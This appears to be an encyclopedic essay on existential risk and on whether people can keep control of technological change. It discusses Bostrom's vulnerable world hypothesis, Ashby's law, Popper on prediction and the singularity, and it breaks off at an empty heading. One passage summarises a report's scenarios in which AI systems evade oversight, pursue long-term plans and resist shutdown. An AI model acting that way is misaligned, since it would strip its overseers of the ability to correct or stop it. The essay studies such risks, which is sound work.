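# Losing Human Control over Technological Change: The Existential Risk and the Prospects for Keeping Control

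## What it means to control technological change

Technological change is the invention, improvement and spread of techniques and machines, taken as one process across society. No one controls the whole process, because firms, laboratories and armies each decide what to build, buyers decide what to keep, and later generations inherit the results. Some philosophers and scientists worry that technological change could destroy humanity, or permanently spoil its future, if people can no longer foresee or change its direction. This worry is older than artificial intelligence (AI), though much of the evidence for it now comes from AI. It also covers nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and any other technology powerful enough to do damage on that scale.

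Economists often follow Joseph Schumpeter in dividing technological change into three stages, which EBSCO's *Microeconomics and Technical Change* lists as invention, innovation and diffusion. Someone has an idea, someone turns it into a usable product, and other people adopt it. Each stage is a separate chance to intervene for anyone who wants to control technology. A government that could not have stopped an invention may still be able to ban its sale.

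### Existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, for example, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

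The second half of that definition extends it beyond extinction. Bostrom named four kinds of existential disaster, and only one of them, the "bang", is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what would have been desirable, perhaps because one tyrant or one badly designed machine fixed its goals. In a "whimper", such a civilisation drifts slowly and irrevocably until the things people value have all but vanished. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, points out that many writers use the term for extinction alone. The wider sense is more useful for questions about control, since people can lose the power to direct their future even if they all survive.

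In the wide sense of existential risk, permanent stagnation is itself an existential disaster, so halting technology for good would not avoid the risk. Bostrom accepts this and argues that without technology the chance of avoiding disaster would be nil. Someone who thinks a stable world at today's level of technology would be a perfectly good future will disagree, more about values than about facts.

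Bostrom's view of what humanity might become is close to transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go well beyond present human limits. Many transhumanists accept that technology could end humanity, and hope to meet the danger by making people more capable. Who counts as "humanity" matters to them. In an FAQ quoted on LessWrong's *existential risk* page, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded, explains that the word does not mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*. On that reading, it need not be a catastrophe if enhanced descendants gradually replace present-day humans.

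### What control requires

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This definition starts from what people want to get done, whereas in ordinary speech control suggests one thing dominating another. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner does not control the lottery, because they cannot win it reliably. The definition also covers revising goals, since some will always turn out to be out of reach.

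Whoever sets the goals also needs some means of reaching them, which Chin and colleagues call a system. The goal-setter can be part of that system. When the United States set out to put a man on the moon, up to 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, including parts of the government that had set the goal. Humanity is an extreme case, because the people who would have to choose a direction for technology also build, buy and use it.

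Chin and colleagues set out four requirements for control, beginning with the ability to set and reset goals. They give the example of a tourist who finds the road to the airport blocked and can save the holiday only by changing the route or rebooking the flight. Humanity has no central authority to reset its goals, which emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating each other. It sometimes makes something like a joint decision, and Chin and colleagues cite the United Nations' development goals and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. But global emissions kept rising after Kyoto, so the treaty is better evidence that humanity can set a goal than that it can reach one.

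Chin and colleagues allow observers to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, which they admit is rather subjective. Taken too far, this would make loss of control impossible to detect, because whatever humanity ended up doing could be interpreted as what it had wanted. The framework is more reliable for goals that people state in advance, or that nearly everybody shares, such as not going extinct.

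Control also requires a working control loop. Someone has to sense what is happening, decide what to do about it, intervene, and then sense again, because the intervention will have changed things. Any of these steps can fail. Air France Flight 447 crashed after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the crew lost control. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers correctly identified the danger that cold posed to its rubber seals, but managers under schedule pressure decided to launch anyway.

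Chin and colleagues give the ozone layer as their example of a loop that worked at the scale of humanity. Scientists detected that the layer was thinning because of CFCs, a family of chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments agreed to ban them and enforced the bans, and the layer is gradually recovering. They did this without a world government, which is some reason to think that the lack of a central authority makes control harder but not impossible. But this is a single case, and a fairly easy one. Bostrom mentions ozone-destroying chemicals as a technology for which imperfect enforcement may be enough. A few violations do limited harm, whereas a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could end humanity.

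Even a good loop fails if the available responses are too weak, too slow or too few. A weak heater will not keep a room warm in a blizzard, however accurate its thermostat, and neither will a powerful heater whose thermostat takes a reading only once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice. For example, in 2014 the Swiss air force had the aircraft to respond to an incident but operated only during business hours, so when one occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians.

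Humanity's range of responses has traditionally come from its diversity. Many peoples and institutions do things differently and fail for unrelated reasons, so one shock rarely brings them all down. Chin and colleagues think this diversity is eroding. They cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88% of the market through which businesses connect their software to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. If most organisations rely on a few similar models, they may all make the same mistake at once. The market share measures concentration, but it doesn't show how closely the models' errors coincide.

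The fourth requirement is that the parts of the system have aligned goals. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. If one manager at a company keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output, the company has a problem even if both are excellent at their jobs. States have the same problem on a larger scale when each arms itself for its own security, which can leave all of them less secure.

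An authority strong enough to fix the alignment problem by bringing everyone into line could damage both the diversity of responses and the ability to change goals. Chin and colleagues observe that rules forcing the parts of a system to cooperate usually also narrow what the parts can do when something unexpected happens. And Bostrom's list of existential disasters includes a misguided world government that holds on to power permanently.

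### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The idea that control requires enough different responses has an exact form, called the law of requisite variety. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations), published it in 1956. "Variety" here means the number of different states or moves that something has.

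In a simple example, a disturbance moves a clock's only hand to any of the 12 hours, and a regulator then tries to bring it back to the same place every time. The regulator has only 3 responses: leave the hand alone, turn it back 4 hours, or turn it back 8. If the hand is at 1 through 4, the regulator leaves it there. It turns the hand back 4 hours if it is at 5 through 8, and 8 hours if it is at 9 through 12. The hand always ends up somewhere from 1 to 4, so the regulator has reduced 12 possible outcomes to 4.

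No plan can reduce the number of possible outcomes below 4. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least one response must handle 4 or more disturbances. Turning the hand back by a fixed amount takes different starting hours to different finishing hours, so those disturbances lead to at least 4 different outcomes. In general, if each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, which here is 12 ÷ 3 = 4. To bring the hand to the same hour every time, the regulator would need 12 responses.

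Mathematicians usually state the law in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. The web article *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it in this form, with one extra term:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses and V(E) that of the outcomes. In the clock example, using base-2 logarithms, the minimum V(E) is about 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, or 2² = 4 outcomes. K stands for buffering, the differences that disappear without any response, as when thick walls keep a room at about the same temperature through a warm night and a cool one. Suppose nobody cares whether the hand points to 1 or 2, or to 3 or 4, and so on around the dial. Each response now merges the disturbances in pairs, so K equals 1 and the minimum falls from 4 outcomes to 2.

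In technology, the disturbances are new inventions and new uses of old ones, and the responses are laws, treaties, defences and changes of habit. If the kinds of danger multiply while the responses and the buffering stay the same, the smallest achievable range of outcomes widens. This is a useful way to think, but it is less precise than the arithmetic makes it look, because nobody has a list of the disturbances. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applying the law to institutions and nations more art than science.

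The law also assumes that each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, and many social responses don't. A ban on one ingredient, for example, can block a hundred different weapons. The law therefore does not prove that humanity needs a separate response to every new technology. Having many responses does not guarantee success either, because people may choose the wrong one, or choose the right one too late.

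### Predictive capacity and steering capacity

Control over technological change involves two distinct abilities. Predictive capacity is how well people can foresee which technologies will be developed, when, and with what effects. Steering capacity is how much people can change which technologies are developed, when, and how they are used.

People can foresee a development without being able to prevent it. As Bostrom notes, observers predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. Foresight gave neither side a way to trust that if it stopped, the other would too.

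CFCs are an example of the reverse, control without early foresight. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and more than forty years passed before anyone warned that they could destroy ozone. Governments still managed to get rid of them. Some foresight was involved, because governments had forecasts of further damage by the time they acted, and it is hard to see how anyone could control a technology without some idea of what their actions will do. But nobody foresaw the damage when CFCs were invented and came into wide use. A thermostat works in much the same way, turning on the heat only after the room has become cold.

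Prediction matters much more for existential risks than for ordinary ones because there may be nobody left to correct an error afterwards. Societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents largely by trial and error, but Bostrom argues that this approach is futile when the first error may be the last. A civilisation that steers technology well but predicts it poorly could thrive for centuries and then be destroyed by a technology whose dangers it didn't foresee.

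Steering technological change is a matter of degree. Bostrom doubts that anyone can prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed. He thinks people can affect how fast various technologies arrive and perhaps in what order, and he adds that the extent of this power depends on who "we" are. A government, a company and humanity as a whole each have a different amount of it.

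### Losing control of a machine and losing control of technology

Most writing about AI and "loss of control" is about people losing the ability to constrain a particular AI system. Chin and colleagues distinguish this from people losing the ability to influence the world in the ways they want. Writers often imply that the first loss leads to the second. Sometimes it might, but that claim needs an argument.

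People can lose control of a machine and still achieve their larger goal. If a delivery driver crashes, the company can send another truck. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments ruptured, but it sank because the iceberg opened five. A local failure matters less when the larger system has spare capacity and failures come one at a time.

Chin and colleagues hold that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, a case that gets less attention. For example, two booksellers on Amazon each used software to reprice their stock, and the interaction between the two programs drove the price of one book above $23 million. No AI had taken control, and neither seller wanted a price that no one would pay. Similarly, no one controls an arms race, even though each state commands the missiles it built. Chin and colleagues see a slow version of this loss of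 control in what other researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles.

On this account, control is always held by a particular actor at a particular level, so the question "are humans in control of technology?" has no single answer. An engineer may control a reactor while the government does not control the spread of reactor technology. Some writers argue that humanity as a whole never had control to lose. Chin and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody ever had total control, and that the failures to worry about are the ones from which nobody can recover.

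## The argument that losing control could doom humanity

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, argued that technology was heading for a crisis that did not depend on accidents or human error. He had designed a computer that helped to build the hydrogen bomb, and he thought nuclear weapons were only the most extreme case of a general problem. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, added that machines might act too fast for their owners to stop them. Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, worried in *Why the future doesn't need us* about technologies that can copy themselves. Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asked what would happen if some invention destroyed, by default, any civilisation that made it.

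Between them they supply an argument with five premises:

1. Technology keeps becoming more powerful.
2. Some of the technologies people could develop, alone or in combination, would be ruinous.
3. Avoiding ruin takes foresight and the ability to steer.
4. People can lose these abilities, or lack them at the moment that matters.
5. Some of the resulting losses are irreversible.

If all five are true, losing control of technology could end humanity or permanently spoil its future, but the argument doesn't show that this is likely. That would require showing that ruinous technologies are within reach and that people will probably fail to avoid them, which Bostrom doesn't try to do. He calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

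### Growing power on a planet of fixed size

Von Neumann began by observing that people mainly used the industrial revolution's cheaper energy, better means of control and faster communication to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time. They did so because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities. Firms, armies and states grew to cover more ground, and the world could absorb the strain as long as there was more ground to cover. By 1940, von Neumann wrote, even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to stand alone as military units, and he expected that soon no country would be large enough.

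This premise requires technology to improve only until it can affect the whole planet, which it already can in some areas. In 1955 von Neumann noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. It is easier to predict that technology will become more powerful than to predict which technologies will. Von Neumann also thought that energy might be free in a few decades and that people would probably be altering the climate on purpose by then, and neither has happened.

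Von Neumann thought it was impossible to keep the useful technologies and give up the dangerous ones, because they are largely the same technologies. For example, someone who knew how to improve a climate would also know how to wreck an enemy's. Governments that tried to keep military science secret succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A permanent ban would need a worldwide authority to enforce it, and he thought a world capable of creating such an authority would already have solved its international problems.

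Joy disagreed. He thought the only realistic option was "relinquishment", giving up technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His best example was the United States, which gave up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries. That example counts against von Neumann's claim that nobody can ever separate the harmful from the useful. But weapons programmes are easier to separate than most technologies, and Joy conceded that genetics, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics do not divide neatly into military and commercial work.

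### Ruinous inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology.

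To show what a black ball might look like, he changes one fact about physics. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. He imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The physicist who discovered this could try to keep it secret, but to persuade colleagues to stop publishing he would have to hint at the reason. If the government banned nuclear physics, physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. And no one could remove all the glass and metal from the world.

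In this scenario, many bombs together would end civilisation, though no single one would. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. A technology that was much harder to use could also be ruinous if one use did enough damage. For example, if a team of five semi-skilled people could spend a year making a germ that kills billions, only one team would need to succeed.

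The full hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly the present state of the world. In this condition, police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, and states have no dependable way to solve global problems when their vital security is at stake. People also have many different motives. Most people are substantially self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Leaving this condition would take far more surveillance, far stronger global government, or both.

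Ruin could also come from people with ordinary motives. During the Cold War, each superpower had missiles on submarines that the other could not find, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, one side might have attacked simply out of fear that the other would strike first. Bostrom also imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, that warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Billions of people would each contribute a little to the disaster, and none could prevent it alone.

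Finally, people could destroy themselves by accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. But in 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test would yield about 6 megatons, or 8 at most, and it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

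None of this proves that a black ball exists. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence either way, since nobody would be around to record an extinction. But Bostrom's hypothesis only requires devastation, which he defines as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. People would survive to record such an event, so the fact that technology has not yet caused one is stronger evidence against a black ball, though most technology so far has been weaker than what people have now.

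Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks a similar question about "recipes for ruin", simple instructions, cheap to follow, that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks people will probably discover some if science continues under its present institutions. He admits that this rests partly on intuition, and suspects that physicists and chemists find the idea more plausible than economists do because they have a better sense of what might still be undiscovered in the physical world. In 1900, it would have sounded absurd that someone could destroy a city by bringing two lumps of metal together in the right way.

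Biology offers some less speculative evidence. Nielsen mentions researchers who accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and later work that made it deadly even to vaccinated mice. This has raised concern that someone could do the same to smallpox. Joy's warnings about nanotechnology have held up less well so far. He thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but 2020 passed without one. His general point about copying doesn't depend on that date. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a germ or a self-copying machine can multiply after its maker loses control of it.

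The urn is misleading in one respect, because the colour of a ball can depend on what people did before drawing it. A germ that would devastate one population may barely affect another that is already immune. A long-range missile is less dangerous if someone has already built an effective shield. Nielsen concludes that whether a technology is ruinous often depends on the surrounding conditions and on the order in which technologies arrive. He allows that there may be exceptions, "dominant" recipes for ruin that would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. The second premise therefore contains two claims. Some technologies would quite plausibly be ruinous if they arrived tomorrow, but it is much less certain that any would be ruinous however well people prepared.

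### Why foresight and steering might fail

Humanity has sometimes avoided disaster without much foresight or steering. Nuclear weapons, for example, happen to be hard to make because of the physics. But if people keep inventing things, they cannot count on every dangerous technology being hard to make. The third premise is therefore best understood as a claim about what it takes to avoid ruin reliably.

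Von Neumann doubted that a grand plan would help. He thought that nobody could predict the social effects of new technology and that most first guesses were wrong. Later writers proposed that a "singularity" might put a hard limit on prediction. Von Neumann recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". But this is still trial and error, which is little help against a germ that kills billions on its first release.

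Wiener explained how people could lose control even of a machine they had built and could in principle switch off. If a machine acts faster than its operators can understand it, their criticism may come long after it could be useful, just as a driver may hit a wall before having time to brake. Operators may also be able to stop a machine but not know when they should. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory set to maximise output bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

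Wiener had some evidence that machines could outperform their makers. By 1960, a checkers program could learn to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. This program and the case of the bankrupt bottle-maker show that people can lose control of a machine that works exactly as they set it up. But neither example involves harm on a global scale, so they do not show that losing control will be catastrophic.

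He also saw that, while a machine may act too fast for a person to supervise, science may develop too slowly, a problem that applies to technological change as a whole. Science develops over such long periods that fifty years of it are like a day in one person's life. An individual scientist sees only a small part of the process and can never fully check whether it still serves human ends.

As in the nuclear arms race, people may foresee a danger and still feel unable to stop. Bostrom imagines that the wartime calculations had shown a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years of study. The leaders of the bomb project would have badly wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. In 2000, Joy saw commercial competition having a similar effect and described the world as entering the new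 century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". He did not think it was too late to change course.

Bostrom worries that a society can get into danger without losing any control, if its technology becomes more powerful while its control stays the same. No government has ever been able to stop every determined individual, and states have never had a reliable way to settle their most serious conflicts. People managed without these abilities because the available technologies were not destructive enough, or not easy enough to use, to make such control essential.

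### From loss of control to an existential catastrophe

Most losses of control are survivable, so the argument needs several more steps to reach an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) sets out these steps for AI, and most of them apply to other technologies too. Something dangerous has to have real effects, the effects have to spread widely, and attempts to stop them have to fail. The result has to be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and people then have to fail to preserve or rebuild what matters. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. For instance, an AI system that escapes its operators may have no means of doing large-scale harm.

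Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three ways losing control could end. The first is human extinction. The second is irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a civilisation with a worthwhile future. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and even rich but have lost any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it.

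Each case needs different evidence. Someone who argues that humanity could go extinct has to explain what would kill people in remote places who depend little on modern infrastructure. For collapse, the hard part is explaining why the survivors could never rebuild, even over centuries. Disempowerment doesn't require a disaster. Joy quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, in which people leave more and more decisions to machines until switching them off "would amount to suicide". But people often take back decisions they have delegated, so dependence would be permanent only if something also prevented them from doing so.

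Bostrom's threshold for devastation falls well short of any of these outcomes. The death of 15% of the world's population would mean more than a billion deaths, but humanity could recover. He mentions a stricter version of his hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, but chose the lower threshold because destruction on that scale would already justify drastic measures. Someone could therefore accept the vulnerable world hypothesis and still think extinction is very unlikely.

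Sienicki and Sienicki express the point as a formula. Let p be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if the catastrophe happens. Then

probability of an existential outcome by way of a catastrophe = p × (1 − Q)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of avoiding the permanent outcomes afterwards is 95%, which leaves a 5% chance of not avoiding them. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to a permanent outcome is then 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The chance of slow disempowerment without any catastrophe has to be added separately. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate the numbers needed for the formula.

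The fifth premise, irreversibility, is true of extinction but easy to overstate for other outcomes. Dangerous knowledge is very hard to get rid of. Bostrom points out that even if civilisation collapsed and people forgot how to make an easily built nuclear bomb, they would rediscover it once they resumed nuclear physics. But the danger can end even if the knowledge remains. Bostrom says a vulnerability "closes" when people can afford a technology that keeps the damage to an acceptable level.

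### Whether people can bring the risk down

Even a small yearly risk of existential catastrophe makes one almost certain in the long run if the risk never falls. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 0.2% every year. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 99.8% in any one year, but only about 37% over 500 years (0.998^500) and about 14% over 1,000 years, and it keeps falling towards zero.

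Now suppose the risk starts at the same 0.2% a year but declines smoothly, halving every 50 years. The yearly risk at time t is 0.002 × 2^(−t/50), which adds up to about 0.144 over 500 years. The chance of survival is e^(−0.144), or about 87%. It stays at about 87% over any longer period, because almost all the danger comes in the first few centuries.

The two futures look the same at the start, and the risk in the second falls by only about 1.4% a year. That small annual decline turns near-certain disaster in the long run into a good chance of lasting indefinitely. However, if the risk stays at 0.2% for a century before it begins to halve, the chance of surviving the 500 years drops from 87% to 71%.

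Real risks would not follow such smooth curves. A black ball could make one decade far more dangerous than the others, and a single event with a 50% chance of ending humanity would cut the 87% to about 43%. Still, the calculation shows that anyone who thinks humanity is doomed must believe either that the yearly risk won't fall fast enough or that people are unlikely to survive some particular danger, not just that some risk will always remain.

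### How likely experts think it is

Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk of human extinction. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". These are personal judgements, and Joy gave no period for either. The period matters because a 30% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.36% a year, but over five centuries it is about 0.07% a year.

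For AI, the broadest recent assessment is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February 2026 with contributions from over 100 experts and advice from a panel nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. It covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, which could happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the contributors caution that experts' views on the likelihood of this vary widely. They also note that AI agents, which act more independently than chatbots, leave people less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm. Wiener described much the same problem in 1960.

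AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the finding that current systems lack the capabilities for full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. AI has advanced a good deal since February, so that finding may already be out of date. It also covers only whether AI could escape human control, not whether humanity would fail to recover.

Optimists reply that growing knowledge brings defences as well as dangers. The historical record supports them. Bostrom himself describes the overall effect of invention so far as overwhelmingly positive. The world's population is about a thousand times larger than it was ten thousand years ago, and in the last two centuries people have lived longer and better. Von Neumann was gloomy but thought humanity had a "congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". Replying to Joy, Kurzweil (2000)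 argued that the new technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a philosopher's reply to Joy, criticises relinquishment as unrealistic.

Joy did not trust defences against these technologies. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous self-copying ones. Joy objected that it might malfunction and attack living things, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also claimed that any shield against these technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. That is too sweeping, since a vaccine is usually much safer than the disease. But the optimists can't assume that every danger has a safe defence, or that the defence will be ready before the danger arrives.

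Nielsen accepts that humanity has dealt surprisingly well with the problems technology has created, and says he would probably leave the worry to later generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. He worries that a mind far more capable than any human could speed up discovery so much that new dangers arrive faster than people can deal with them. Even if perfectly obedient, it might give a malicious user enormous power. Better defences would help against many of these dangers, but perhaps not all. For example, Nielsen considers it logically possible, though implausible, that there is a cheap and easy way to make a large black hole on the earth's surface. If there were, he thinks the only protection would probably be to suppress the research that leads to it.

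## Why future technology may be unpredictable in principle

People can hold back research that leads to a dangerous technology only if they can tell where it leads. Sometimes they can't tell because they lack data or haven't thought hard enough, and better methods would help. But some philosophers and writers have argued that certain technological changes are impossible to foresee by any method.

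### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his name for the belief that history follows laws which allow people to predict its course, as many Marxists thought. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out Popper's summary of his case, which has five steps:

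1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper reasoned that anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

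Popper admitted that this reasoning was not a logical proof. He later published a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, the predictor would need the result of a calculation before finishing it. But an outsider who already knows more does not face this obstacle. In 1840, for example, a British engineer could have made a decent guess at what railways would do to a country that had none. Popper's argument therefore applies mainly to invention and less to diffusion, when a technology already exists and the question is who will adopt it.

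Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now, but that doesn't prove there will be any. Similarly, a teacher can't prove that students will get some exam questions wrong by pointing out that they don't know the answers they don't know. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will very probably continue, because there have been so many in the past. That probability is enough to make technology difficult to control, but it makes Popper's conclusion a likely inference from experience rather than a logical proof.

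People can also know that a discovery is coming without knowing its content. In 1990 the organisers of the Human Genome Project expected to sequence human DNA within 15 years, although they did not yet know most of the sequence. They finished in 2003. Mises Wire mentions people who predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to build a set. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, 24 years before anyone discovered nuclear fission, but his bombs, unlike real ones, keep exploding for days. Such a vague warning might have prompted a government to think about treaties, but nobody could have used it to design a defence.

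Popper thought that people can know something about the future. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he distinguished conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", from prophecies, of the form "Y will happen". Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same movements. Human society is not isolated or repetitive in this way, and it is a single process that nobody has seen run before. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, Popper remarks that even the most careful observation of one caterpillar won't help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

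Natural laws also let people rule things out. Popper pointed out that any such law can be rephrased as a prohibition, like the proverb that you can't carry water in a sieve. Forecasters can be sure that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, even if they have no idea what people will build.

Trends are less reliable than laws, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Moore's law, despite its name, is a trend: computer hardware capacity doubles about every two years. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept the trend going by putting far more labour and money into research. Moore's law was useful for planning computers, but to predict how long it would last, a forecaster also had to predict how much companies would spend.

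### Good and Vinge on minds greater than human

Popper's argument applies to any society that is still learning. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected a sharper break when something more intelligent than humans takes over invention.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought that someone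 would probably build it in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described several routes to superhuman intelligence, including computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and biology. Vinge noted that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out ideas in their heads. Minds that could do this much faster than humans would outpace them in the same way. Vinge called the arrival of such minds the singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". Forecasters know roughly what people want, how fast they work and what they find difficult, but this knowledge would help little in predicting discoveries made by very different minds.

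Vinge had already run into this problem as a writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection of trying to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Good's reasoning has a gap, because a machine that can design a better machine may not be able to design a much better one, or do it quickly. Thorstad argues that a singularity requires extraordinarily fast growth sustained for a long time. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold. In a model of Bostrom's, it does so in under 18 months and approaches infinity almost immediately afterwards. In a well-known 1960 model, world population followed the same kind of curve and became infinite in 2026. Thorstad adds that research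 usually becomes harder as people use up the easy ideas. After adjusting for inflation, each billion dollars of drug research produced over forty drugs approved by the American regulator in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

Thorstad wrote before the rapid AI progress of 2025 and 2026. That progress weakens any suggestion that growth is about to level off, but it doesn't prove that growth can continue through several more orders of magnitude. If he is right, people would have time to study each generation of machines before the next arrived, and could revise their models instead of discarding them. Even then, they would find it hard to predict what minds much better than their own would invent.

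Vinge seems to have meant that the world after the singularity would be harder to understand, not that nobody could know anything about it. The stronger claim would contradict his own prediction that "the human era will be ended". The economist Robin Hanson questioned him in an online debate, and wrote in *Singularity* (1998) that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Hanson had little objection to Vinge's other phrase, "qualitatively less understandable".

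In his contribution to *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), Bostrom criticised the stronger claim that people can know nothing about what would follow the singularity. If that were true, he argued, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, since they couldn't tell which actions would help. He thought they could know quite a lot, because a superintelligence would be very good at making the world fit its values, and anyone who knew those values could predict much of what the world would become.

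### Predicting the winner but not the moves

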